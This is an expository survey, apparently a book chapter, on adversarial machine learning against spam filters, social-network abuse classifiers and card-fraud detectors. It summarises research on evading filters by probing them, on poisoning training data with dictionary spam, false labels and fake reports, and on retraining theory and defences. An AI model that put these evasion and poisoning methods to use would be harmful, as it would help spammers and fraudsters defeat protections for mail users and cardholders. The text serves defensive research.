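This happened because retraining discarded what the filter had learned from earlier spam. Suppose the filter treats one group of words, A, as the strongest sign of legitimate mail. The spammer pads messages with A, the filter catches most of them, and the next naive Bayes model learns that A indicates spam. The spammer then switches to another group, B. The latest spam no longer contains A, so a model fitted to it treats A as a sign of legitimate mail again, and the spammer goes back to A.

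Each new model was trained only on the latest round. If the training data had also included the earlier rounds, group A would still have appeared in about half of all recorded spam, far more often than in legitimate mail.

### A spammer who does not follow the model

The calculation depends on strong assumptions. Each side knows the other's costs and utilities, the spammer assumes the filter makes no allowance for an attack, and the filter is designed on the assumption that the spammer always chooses the lowest-cost disguise. The original training data must also be free of tampering.

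A spammer who knows that the filter anticipates the lowest-cost disguise can defeat it by adding more words than necessary. Suppose four weaker words are available, each lowering the score by 0.35 at a cost of 1. Adding them to the first three brings the message to 1.7 below the threshold. Without the strongest word it would still be 0.1 below, so no single word is necessary. This message is not the lowest-cost disguise of any original, so the filter treats it as unaltered and lets it through. The disguise costs 7 instead of 3, which is still less than the 20 that success is worth.

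Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, call the assumptions about the spammer unrealistic and doubt that the approach would work against imperfect but persistent opponents. The assumption of complete knowledge is the easiest to test, because researchers can measure how much an outsider can learn about a filter by sending it messages.

### Learning about a filter by probing it

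*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks that John Graham-Cumming, a developer of the free spam filter POPFile, tried on it in 2004. He first added random words to a short spam message, without using any feedback on which versions were delivered. Only 0.04% of them got through. He then put a remote image in each message so that he could tell when it had been delivered, and trained a second filter on the words that had worked. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through.

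So Graham's claim that spammers can't discover a recipient's innocent words holds only if they get no feedback. But the attack takes 10,000 messages to reach one mailbox, and Graham-Cumming himself called it impractical. An email program that blocks remote images stops it.

Probing a shared filter is more worthwhile because the same words work on everybody's mail. Lowd and Meek trained two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both methods add up word weights, but maximum entropy chooses the weights to separate the two classes as well as possible.

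The simulated attacker starts with a legitimate message that the filter passes and a spam message that it blocks. The attacker changes the legitimate message into the spam one word at a time until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word and lie close to the filter's threshold. The attacker then adds each word in a dictionary separately to the blocked version to find which words get it through. Further tests can rank those words by strength.

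The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| How the attacker chose words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in ordinary English, rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| The first good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The best words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

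Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam because spammers had already used so many of them. The maximum entropy filter made fewer errors on ordinary mail but was easier to defeat by probing, since it gave some words very large weights. Whether about 60,000 tests are worthwhile depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek think even 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

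In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) consider any linear classifier, meaning one that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. They ask whether an attacker who sees only its decisions can find a disguise that takes close to the least possible effort, using a number of tests that grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the number of features. They prove that when features vary continuously, the attacker can get as close to the minimum effort as desired. When features are either present or absent, such as words, and are all equally hard to change, the attacker can always find a disguise that takes at most twice the minimum effort.

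The method for words begins with a legitimate message and counts each difference from the spammer's ideal message as one change. The attacker undoes changes one at a time whenever the filter still passes the result, then tries to replace two changes with one. When no such step works, the disguise uses at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker does not have to reconstruct the filter, which could be infeasible because even determining whether a given word can ever affect the decision is computationally intractable in the worst case.

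The method did better than the guarantee on the Hotmail filters. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the typical disguise against naive Bayes took 23 changes, and the worst needed only 50% more changes than the minimum. Finding a disguise took a median of 261,000 tests, though limiting the search to the 1,000 most common words cut that to 25,000. In 16% of the attempts against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, the attacker never found a starting pair of messages, so the attack failed.

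Complete knowledge is therefore a reasonable approximation for a spammer who has plenty of time and a free account protected by the filter, but a worse one for a card thief, who risks losing a stolen card with every test.

Adding random errors to the filter's answers would do little to stop an attacker, who can repeat each test and average them out. Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was frequent retraining. The attacks cut the amount of spam that the filters blocked by 63% to 99.9%, but after retraining on padded messages the filters blocked about as much as they had before the attacks. The attacker in this test kept using the old word lists, so the test does not show what happens when spammers probe the new filter. Lowd and Meek assume, and say they hope, that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

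### Committing to a classifier first

A defender can work out how spammers would respond to each possible classifier and choose one on that basis, instead of reacting to their last move. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and responds. Brückner and Scheffer applied it to adversarial prediction in 2011.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls the leader Jury and the follower Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant changes its features if the benefit of a better decision exceeds the cost of the change. Finding even an approximately optimal classifier is computationally intractable in general, but for a natural class of cost functions, Jury can get arbitrarily close to the best result knowing only the costs and a sample of labelled cases. Jury therefore needs much less information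 than the defender in the 2004 model, but Contestant still sees the exact classifier. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), the classifier is unpublished and Contestant has to estimate it from examples.

Anticipating manipulation can harm honest people. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which everyone with a score of 50 or more deserves to pass, but Jury sets the threshold at 52 to allow for manipulation. This works if nobody can raise a score by more than two points, since someone at 49 would need three. But people at 50 and 51, who deserve to pass, have to raise their scores to 52. The harm is worse in spam filtering, because legitimate senders don't know they have to adapt, so the higher threshold blocks their mail.

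### The condition under which retraining converges

Most operators don't solve such games. They retrain on recent data and hope that the process settles down. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when it does. With D(θ) again the distribution of data that a model with parameters θ causes, retraining chooses

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θₜ),

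where the loss measures how badly the model does on a case z. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it causes returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that it itself would cause. The best choice for the leader in a Stackelberg game is an optimal model in this sense, but not necessarily a stable one.

The convergence theorem uses three quantities:

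- **Sensitivity, ε.** For any two models, W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that one must move the data to turn one distribution into the other. A small ε means that opponents respond only slightly to a small change in the model.
- **Strong convexity, γ.** The loss, as a function of the parameters, curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, so it has one clear minimum.
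- **Joint smoothness, β.** The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

The proof follows one round of retraining. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they cause differ by at most εd. That changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd, and the new minimum moves by at most βεd/γ because of the curvature. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of about a thousand. If the ratio is 1 or more, the distance might not shrink.

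Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining never converges. The model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 0 causes an outcome of 1, so retraining moves the prediction to 1. The outcome then becomes 0, and retraining moves the prediction back to 0. The spammer's two groups of words alternate in much the same way.

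They also simulated credit scoring with data on 18,357 people, who changed three features, such as their number of open credit lines, in response to the model. Retraining converged within a few rounds when people responded weakly but failed to converge when they responded strongly. But the condition is demanding. In this simulation γ was about 0.054 and β at least 2, so ε had to be below 0.027, which means people could shift a feature by less than 0.027 standard deviations when its weight in the model changed by one unit.

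Retraining can converge even when the condition is not met. A variant that moved the model only one small step per round has a stricter condition, which none of the simulations met, but it still converged when responses were weak.

### Whether spam and fraud meet the condition

The defender can partly control whether the loss meets these requirements. Logistic regression, which the credit simulation uses, meets them once engineers add a penalty on large weights. Neural networks generally don't, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without convexity, but under a different assumption about how the data respond.

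Sensitivity is harder to satisfy because it depends on the opponents. Suppose two innocent words lower a message's score by 0.70 and 0.69, and a spammer needs only one of them, so he uses the first. If retraining reduces the first value by 0.01 and increases the second by 0.01, the second word becomes the better one and the spammer switches the whole campaign to it. The closer the two values are, the smaller the change in the model that causes this switch, so no finite ε is large enough and the condition fails whatever γ and β are.

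Real populations may respond more smoothly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that perfectly informed, rational people would either move exactly to the threshold or not move at all, so their scores would pile up at the threshold and leave a gap just below it. American credit scores from 2003 show no pile-up, although lenders commonly used 620 as a cutoff. If people respond to slightly mistaken ideas of the classifier, and their mistakes differ, the combined response becomes smooth and stable models exist again.

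Spammers might behave like this if each knows the filter imperfectly, but probably not if they have all probed the same filter. They would then be more like the New York teachers in another of Jagadeesan and colleagues' examples, who knew the exact pass mark and could adjust their students' exam scores. Those scores jumped at the pass mark until grading reforms around 2012 largely ended the practice. A mixed population doesn't help either, because stable models cease to exist if some people respond perfectly and a random fraction don't respond at all.

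A consideration in favour of convergence is that fraud makes up so little of the data. Lee and Zrnic show that when only part of the data responds to the model, the condition loosens to

ε < γ / ((1 − α)β),

where 1 − α is the largest share that responds in any round. If only the 0.1% of payments that are fraudulent respond, the limit on ε is a thousand times higher. For spam, at nearly half of all email, it is only about twice as high.

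This gives little real relief for payments. A classifier that barely reacts to fraud may settle down easily but also miss most of the fraud. If engineers weight fraud in training to count for half the total, the limit is only twice as high as before, as with spam. If fraudsters respond in jumps, there is still no finite ε to compare with the limit.

The original theorem also assumes that a model produces the same data every time an operator deploys it. This can fail in fraud detection, because fraudsters who learned to evade last year's model can still do so when the bank brings it back. In Lee and Zrnic's mixture, the stable model moves whenever the outside part of the data changes, and retraining can only follow it. Retraining stays close if the outside changes are slow, but if they are fast and unpredictable, the latest data are a poor guide to the next round.

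Spam and fraud therefore probably fail the condition, most clearly when many attackers can test one shared classifier. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that once εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding a stable model by any method can be computationally intractable, even when the loss is well behaved.

### Stable models that perform badly

Even convergence would not guarantee good detection. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when ε is small compared with γ. With stronger responses, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model is the worst one available.

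The most recent theory avoids the condition by not settling on a single final model. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), the operator trains each new model on all the data so far, not just the latest round, and then chooses at random among the models from every round. With a strongly convex loss, this mixture approaches stability however the population responds, even if it responds abruptly to small changes in the model. In the example where the prediction alternated between 0 and 1, models trained on the whole history converge to one half, which is also the optimal prediction. A version of the result covers opponents who respond to every model they have faced.

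This supports the suspicion that the filter in the 2004 game oscillated because it kept forgetting earlier rounds. But the guarantee is only that no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that arrived. Once malicious cases have become identical to legitimate ones, as in Sethi and Kantardzic's toy example, retraining cannot improve the model, and the process is stable even though it detects nothing.

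## Attacks on the training data of spam and abuse filters

If a filter keeps learning from incoming mail, anyone who can send it mail can add to its training data. Dalvi and colleagues assumed in their game that nobody had tampered with the training data. That is reasonable for a filter trained once on old mail, but not for one that retrains every week. The attacker doesn't need to get a message past the filter, because spam that the filter catches and labels correctly also goes into the training data.

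Email security companies were warning by 2006 that spam padded with innocent words could corrupt a filter's training data. Graham-Cumming cites a white paper on the problem by one of them, Postini. When a user marks such a message as spam, the filter begins to count the message's innocent words against legitimate mail.

### Sending the filter a dictionary

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured how much damage an attacker could do to SpamBayes by sending messages that end up in its training data, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes is a free filter based on Graham's ideas that sorts mail into legitimate, spam and "unsure". The researchers assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, for example weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker could write the body of a message but not its header, and every attack message entered the training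 set correctly labelled as spam.

Each attack message contained a list of words. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words in posts on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Those words include slang and misspellings that people also use in email.

SpamBayes scores a word by nearly the same formula as Graham's filter, but it counts the messages that contain the word and doesn't double the count for legitimate mail. It also adjusts the score slightly for rare words. If there are 5,000 training messages of each class, and "pipeline" occurs in 50 legitimate messages and 5 spam messages, its score is 0.09, which is good evidence that a message is legitimate. After 101 dictionary messages are added, 106 spam messages contain the word and its score is 0.68, which suggests spam. The score of a word found in half the legitimate mail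 and a fifth of the spam rises only from 0.29 to 0.30. The attack therefore has the most effect on the scores of less common words that are typical of a particular recipient's mail. Graham had relied on spammers not knowing those words, but an attacker who sends the whole dictionary doesn't need to know them.

Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages from TREC's 2005 collection, half of them spam. When they added 101 messages containing the Usenet word list, so that the attacker controlled 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The English dictionary did less damage. Still, they judged that either version would leave most users with no reason to keep the filter, and a user who turns it off receives all the spam.

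The attack made up only 1% of the messages but a much larger share of the words. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so at 1% it must have contained about three times as many. An operator who looked at message sizes would notice the attack.

An attacker can also target a single message. A company bidding for a contract might send the customer spam full of a rival's name, products and staff, so that the filter learns to block the rival's bid. Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on a mailbox of 5,000 messages with 20 randomly chosen targets. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed only 30% of the words in each target, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets.

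### Rejecting harmful examples

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which tests each message before adding it to the training set. It trains one filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares their errors on 50 others. It does this with five random samples and rejects the message if adding it makes the filter much less accurate.

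On average, each dictionary message reduced the number of correct decisions on the roughly 25 legitimate test messages by at least 6.8, while each ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these two numbers caught every dictionary message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. The researchers called the experiment preliminary. An attacker could probably stay below the threshold with a shorter word list, though each message would then do less harm.

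The defence could not tell attack messages aimed at a single future email from ordinary spam, because the target had not arrived yet and the damage did not show up in the existing mail. It may also reject useful examples. Spam that closely imitates legitimate mail will tend to score as harmful, but this is the spam the filter most needs to learn from.

A second defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to fit the scores after each retraining. This stopped the filter from labelling legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all the real spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training set.

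### Paid workers on Weibo

An attacker who supplies the labels as well as the examples has more options. *Man vs. Machine* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) studied two Chinese websites, ZhuBaJie and SanDaHa, where customers pay people to spread spam or follow accounts on the social network Weibo. The sites published their records to attract workers, so the researchers could collect 20,416 campaigns and identify 28,947 active Weibo accounts that had taken part. They compared these with ordinary accounts on 35 features, such as how often other people commented on an account's posts and whether it posted in bursts.

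They concentrated on four classifiers. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features, and a random forest combines the predictions of many trees. The other two were support vector machines (SVMs), which separate the classes with the widest possible margin. The random forest was the most accurate, at 95% overall and 99% for "professionals" who had completed more than 100 tasks.

To test evasion, the researchers simulated workers who changed some of their features to the median value for normal users. When workers had perfect knowledge of the classifier, changing the best single feature let 20% to 50% of them evade detection, depending on the classifier, and changing five let 99% do so. Real workers can't easily get that knowledge, because they would have to create huge numbers of accounts and wait to see which ones Weibo banned. A more realistic worker changes the features on which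 the account differs most from normal accounts. After 15 such changes, up to 98% of workers evaded one of the SVMs.

Wang and colleagues considered how the websites' administrators could poison the training data. A defender who takes labels from the public records will label every account listed there as malicious, so the administrators could add ordinary Weibo users to the list. As the number of false entries approached the number of real workers, the false positive rate rose by more than 10 percentage points for the random forest and the decision tree, but by less than 5 for one of the SVMs. Carefully chosen false entries did more damage. Adding popular users whose posts drew many comments trained the classifier to treat popularity as a sign of a malicious account.

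| Attack | Held up better | Did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion by workers who know only their own accounts and normal behaviour | Random forest, decision tree | Both SVMs |
| Evasion by workers who know which features matter most | Both SVMs | Random forest, decision tree |
| Ordinary users added to the malicious class | Both SVMs | Random forest, decision tree |
| Workers added to the normal class | Random forest | Decision tree, both SVMs |

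So a defender who chose a random forest because it resisted realistic evasion would have been more exposed to false entries in the list of workers. Wang and colleagues concluded that classifiers that fit the data more closely are easier to attack, but that random forests seem to be an exception. Their result for false entries doesn't fit that exception well.

They also simulated administrators who made all their workers behave more normally, for example by enforcing delays between tasks. This raised error rates by at most about 4 percentage points. False examples did more harm than these real changes in behaviour. They are probably also cheaper for the site, although they make it harder for its customers to find real workers.

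The attacks were simulated using real campaigns and accounts. By late 2013 ZhuBaJie had begun to let only verified participants see its records, which would deprive defenders of labels without poisoning the training data. Defenders could still post tasks as customers and see who accepted them.

### Poison that imitates drift

*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes a further weakness of systems that adapt continuously. Many such systems use a drift detector that monitors the classifier's errors or the statistics of incoming cases. When these begin to change, the detector issues a warning, and the system stores the latest cases and trains a new classifier on them in the background. If the change becomes large enough, the new classifier replaces the old one.

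An attacker can exploit both drift detection and retraining by sending a batch of false examples that resemble one another, as examples of a real new pattern would. The batch triggers the drift alarm and fills the store of examples used to train the replacement classifier. A system that never adapted would have kept its old classifier, and the batch would not have harmed it. Scattered false examples are less likely to trigger an alarm, and an outlier filter may remove some of them, but it won't remove a coherent batch.

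Attackers can also send examples that contradict real drift while it is under way, so that the system adapts slowly or not at all. Even if experts recognise every false example, checking them takes time they could have used to label real cases.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested their own drift detector and five existing ones on twelve data streams. In one experiment they mislabeled 5% to 25% of the cases, and in another they inserted 10 to 100 false patterns of 250 cases each. With 5% or 10% of the cases mislabeled, performance fell but remained acceptable. At higher rates the five existing detectors began to fail, and in many cases the classifiers that relied on them came close to guessing. Korycki and Krawczyk's detector, a small neural network that limits the influence of extreme cases, showed no sharp decline even at 25%.

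No benchmark for such attacks existed, so the researchers had to create the poisoned data themselves. They chose the wrongly labelled cases at random, whereas a real attacker would pick the most damaging ones. They also expected poison to come in occasional bursts and make up a small part of the data, while real drift becomes increasingly common. Spam doesn't reliably follow this pattern. For example, the Nigerian money scams in Fawcett's archive came in a burst, but they were genuine spam that a filter should have learned from.

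### How fast a filter should adapt

Korycki and Krawczyk point out that a learner can't adapt to anything new if it treats everything unfamiliar as an attack. Most operators therefore have to choose how much weight to give recent data.

A filter that trains on fewer recent messages adapts faster when mail changes, but a burst of poisoned messages makes up a larger share of its training set. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 messages a day and the nature of the mail changes completely overnight. If the filter trains on the last 10,000 messages, half of its training set reflects the change after five days. If it trains on the last 100,000, this takes fifty days. But if an attacker sends 100 poisoned messages in one burst, they make up 1% of the smaller training set and only 0.1% of the larger one.

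Training on a longer history doesn't help against a patient attacker. Someone who sends ten poisoned messages every day eventually supplies 1% of either training set. The poison also lasts longer in the larger set, where each message stays for a hundred days instead of ten. Unless the operator can find and remove the poison later, this is a drawback of training on the whole history, which Farina and Perdomo's result supports for its stability.

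Recent experiments suggest that drift alarms are a poor guide to when an operator should slow down. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, showed that data can drift in ways that commonly used detectors miss. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning on data from internet-connected devices, also found that only a tiny share of alarms coincided with poisoning, so an alarm is poor evidence of an attack.

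Checking the labels isn't enough either. The SpamBayes attack used only correct labels, and *SAGE* (2026) notes that correctly labelled poison survives inspections that would immediately expose a false label. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested correctly labelled poison on a malware classifier whose operator retrains it on the most unusual new files. The simulated attacker hid a pattern in harmless programs so that the classifier would associate it with harmless software, then put the same pattern into malware. To succeed, the malware had to fool the classifier and stay out of the 500 most unusual files, which people would inspect. With one drift detector, adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. The detector had to tell the many poisoned files apart, so it learned to place files with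 the pattern further from ordinary harmless software, where they looked unusual again. This protection was an accident of the detector's design, and Yang and colleagues conclude that attackers need to suit their methods to the detector.

### False reports

The best-documented real attacks use the buttons that let people report spam. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, found that spammers had hijacked large numbers of webmail accounts and were using them to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. According to the paper, the filters then mislabelled spam as legitimate, and the spammers' servers could keep sending for longer. These false labels let spam in, whereas those in the SpamBayes attack kept legitimate mail out.

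*Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, reports that Facebook countered similar attempts with reputation scores for reporters and with rate limits. A simple reputation score gives more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports proved correct. A rate limit caps how many reports one account can make. If each account can make ten reports a day and a new account's report has a twentieth of the normal weight, 100 new fake accounts together have the influence of 50 normal reports a day.

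Stein and colleagues acknowledge that attackers respond to rate limits by creating more accounts. Reputation scores make new accounts less useful, but they protect less against stolen accounts, which may have their owners' good records. The spammers in the webmail attack used stolen accounts.

User reports are unreliable even when nobody is attacking. *Íntegro* (2015) cites an estimate by Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, that only 5% of the accounts its staff inspected because of user reports were fake. If an operator trained a classifier directly on such reports, most of the labels would be wrong.

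### Training on a small random sample

Training on a small share of accounts also offers some protection. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a later Facebook classifier for abusive accounts. Its first stage of training uses 30 million easily obtained labels, which cover less than 2% of all accounts, and its second uses 240,000 labels from human reviewers. Xu and colleagues argue that an attacker would need thousands of accounts to get even a few into the first stage as examples of normal behaviour, and tens of thousands to reach the second. Each example would have little influence among millions, and rules or reviewers would easily spot an operation of that size.

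The numbers are plausible. In a 2% sample of two billion accounts, an attacker who controls 1,000 accounts would expect about 20 to be chosen. If only 240,000 of the two billion are chosen for human review, an attacker who controls 10,000 would expect about one to be reviewed.

Random sampling doesn't reduce the attacker's share of the data. Someone who controls 1% of all accounts will control about 1% of a random sample of any size. Facebook's size makes the attack hard, since 1% of two billion accounts is 20 million. On a network with 10,000 members that sampled the same way, an attacker would need only 100 accounts for the same share.

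The argument also applies mainly to the examples of normal accounts, which Facebook chooses at random. Some of the first stage's examples of abuse come from user reports, so an attacker can try to add honest people to them by reporting those people. The human-labelled second stage should correct some of this damage. Reviewers who checked a sample of the first-stage labels found 90% to 95% of them correct, but that figure reflects ordinary errors, not those a determined attacker could cause. Xu and colleagues did not test a poisoning attack, and they concede that opponents who caused human reviewers to make enough mistakes might be able to manipulate the classifier.

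### How often attackers poison deployed filters

Two companies that run filters have described poisoning as a serious problem. Google's Elie Bursztein wrote in the overview *Attacks Against Machine Learning* (2018) that the most common form of poisoning he and his colleagues saw was "model skewing", in which attackers try to shift the boundary between what the classifier treats as good and bad. On its research site, Securelist, the security company Kaspersky describes poisoning as far more dangerous than evasion for one of its own spam models. Attackers can't test messages on that model directly because it is only one component of a larger system, but they may still be able to influence its training data.

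There is little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 of anyone poisoning a deployed spam or abuse filter. The recent studies of malware and connected devices are laboratory experiments. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate makes spam filters significantly less accurate, but this finding also comes from laboratory work. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a poisoned filter can look like one that is merely out of date, and a company that discovers an attack has little reason to publish the details.

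## Payment card fraud and its late, partial labels

A bank may wait weeks to learn that a payment was fraudulent, because the cardholder has to notice it first, whereas a spam filter can learn from a user's click as soon as the user opens the message. Phone companies had the same problem as banks in the 1990s, and researchers at one of them built an early detector that could learn new kinds of fraud from data.

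### Cloned phones

In *Adaptive Fraud Detection*, Fawcett and Provost (1997) tried to detect cloned mobile phones from call records. Mobile phones at the time broadcast two identification numbers without encryption. Thieves picked these up with fairly cheap equipment and programmed them into other phones, and the phone company then billed the thieves' calls to the customer. As with a stolen card number, the thief's activity was mixed with the customer's own.

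Classifying calls one at a time did not work well, because a call that is normal for one customer is strange for another. Their program therefore first searched each defrauded account for rules that separated the thief's calls from the customer's. On one account, for example, a night call from the Bronx had an 89% probability of being fraudulent. The program found 3,630 rules that held on at least two accounts and kept 99 of them.

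The program then measured how much of each customer's calling normally matched each rule, over 30 days without fraud. If a customer averages 5 minutes of night calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, a day with 15 minutes scores (15 − 5)/2 = 5. Finally, it chose the eleven most useful measures, learned a weight for each, and raised an alarm when the weighted sum passed a threshold.

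Fawcett and Provost put the cost of a false alarm at $5 of an analyst's time and that of missed fraud at $0.40 a minute. They tested detectors on sets of 5,000 days of account use, a fifth of which included fraud. With no detection, fraud cost about $18,100. A combination of thirteen hand-built methods reduced the cost to about $6,600, and the learned detector reduced it to about $5,400. The hand-built combination took several person-months to develop, while the learned detector took a few hours of computing, so the company could rebuild it whenever fraud changed.

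They tested adaptation only to changes in the amount of fraud, which they varied from 25% of days down to 1%. They showed that a detector that reset its threshold each time cost less than one that did not. They did not test the detector against thieves who had changed their methods, although they expected such thieves to avoid a quickly adapting detector and look for easier victims.

Fawcett and Provost took their fraud labels from billing disputes. The customer and the phone company agreed on the dates of the fraud, and the company credited most calls between those dates, usually without asking about each one. As a result, some of the customer's own calls were labeled as fraud. Fawcett and Provost waited two weeks before collecting the data so that recent fraud could be discovered.

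The disputes left another trace in the records. The program found that odd values, such as a cell site number of 0, were very strong signs of fraud, because the crediting process sometimes overwrote those fields. A detector that relied on these values would have done very well on old records and failed on new calls, which nobody had credited yet.

### One payment, from authorisation to label

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy €80 shoes from a web shop. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes the checks such a payment goes through, based on a system in routine use.

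Within milliseconds, a server checks that the card is active and that the payment is within the card's balance and spending limit. Hand-written rules then block clearly suspicious payments, such as those to an unsecured website. The payment for the shoes passes both checks, so the system authorises it. The classifier scores the payment only after authorisation, comparing it with the cardholder's usual amounts, shops and locations.

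If the score is among the highest that day, an investigator calls the cardholder, who says she did not buy any shoes. The investigator labels the payment fraudulent, blocks the card and checks its other recent payments. The classifier can learn from these labels when the system retrains it, usually at the end of the day.

If the score is lower, nobody calls. The payment has no label until the cardholder reads her statement and disputes the payment, and the bank processes the dispute. If she never notices a fraudulent payment, the bank assumes after a set time, perhaps a month, that it was legitimate, and the classifier learns from a false label.

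Labels therefore arrive quickly for the payments the classifier flagged and much later for all the others. The same researchers used data from 2013 with about 160,000 payments a day, of which 304 were fraudulent. They assumed that investigators could check 100 alerts a day, or 0.06% of payments. Even if every alert were correct, two thirds of the frauds would stay unlabelled until the cardholder disputed them.

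### Two models instead of one

*Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) found that training a separate model on each kind of label works better than putting both kinds in one training set. The study used 21.8 million online payments by European cardholders from 2013 and early 2014, and another 7.6 million from later in 2014. In its simulation, the 100 payments that the classifier ranked as riskiest each day got labels immediately, and the rest got theirs after seven days.

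One model learned only from the last seven days of investigators' feedback, or 700 payments. The other learned from all the payments of the 16 most recent days with complete labels. The system averaged their probabilities:

P(fraud | x) = ½ P_feedback(fraud | x) + ½ P_delayed(fraud | x).

On the 2013 data, 69.7% of this system's alerts were correct, compared with 56.3% for a single model trained on the pooled labels. On the 2014 data, the figures were 65.7% and 55.9%. The system therefore found 10 to 13 more frauds each day with the same number of checks. Used alone, the feedback model was correct about 60% of the time on both datasets, also better than the pooled model, even though the pooled model was trained on the same kind of feedback and millions more payments.

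The researchers' explanation is that the delayed labels swamp the feedback. The pooled training set has about 2.6 million payments, including about 5,000 frauds. The pooled model is a random forest, and each tree trained on all the frauds and an equal number of legitimate payments drawn at random. Only about 300 of the legitimate payments were false alarms from the feedback. By a rough calculation, the average tree's sample would have included fewer than one of these, though they best show how legitimate behaviour can look like fraud.

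The 2017 paper added 54.8 million payments, from August 2014 to May 2015, and counted cards instead of payments. This is a stricter measure, because a thief who uses one card ten times can produce ten correct alerts but only one useful phone call. The paper also included an ideal model that received every payment's correct label immediately, which no bank could arrange. The table gives the share of the 100 cards checked each day that thieves had used.

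| Labels used for training | 2013 data | 2014–2015 data |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 21% | 25% |
| Both kinds, pooled | 22% | 25% |
| Every label from the last seven days, without delay | 25% | 30% |
| Investigators' feedback only | 32% | 32% |
| Two separate models, averaged | 35% | 37% |

Removing the delay improved precision by 4 or 5 percentage points. Training on feedback alone did better still, so the advantage of feedback can't just be that it is recent. The comparison is not perfectly fair, since the feedback model had 15 days of data and the ideal model had seven. But the most likely reason for the feedback model's advantage is that it learns to tell fraud from payments that resemble it, which determines who gets a phone call. It was the worst of the five models at ranking ordinary payments, which is presumably why averaging it with the delayed model helped.

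Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also compared daily retraining with a model they never updated, using labels delayed by 15 days. On the longer dataset, 23% of the cards flagged by the unchanged model were fraudulent, compared with 24% for a model retrained every day on delayed labels and 38% for the two-model system. On the 2013 data, the figures were 20%, 24% and 38%. The researchers describe the payments as seriously affected by drift, but these averages suggest a milder effect, at least for a bank that has only old labels, because retraining on them added only one percentage point on the longer dataset and four on the 2013 data.

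They also joined months from different times of year to create sudden changes. Across ten such streams, precision fell by 7.7% for the two-model system and by 12.5% for the delayed model. Such tests mix changes in fraud with changes in how much fraud there is to find. In one of the three streams in the 2015 paper, the two-model system's precision rose from 60% to 71% after the join.

### Payments that never get a label

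The shoe payment went through, so the cardholder could eventually dispute it. If a rule or classifier had blocked it, there would have been no charge to dispute. A thief whose payment fails will not complain, but an honest customer may also say nothing and shop elsewhere, so the bank learns almost nothing from the lack of a complaint.

Blocking is common in online shops, where the classifier often decides before the sale. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes such systems from experience at Microsoft. A decision typically takes between 20 milliseconds and a second. If the shop has reviewers, they give their verdict within minutes or hours. A chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank reclaims the money, can take weeks or months to reach the shop. The system's own rejections are available immediately, but Mao and colleagues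 warn that they may be unreliable as labels.

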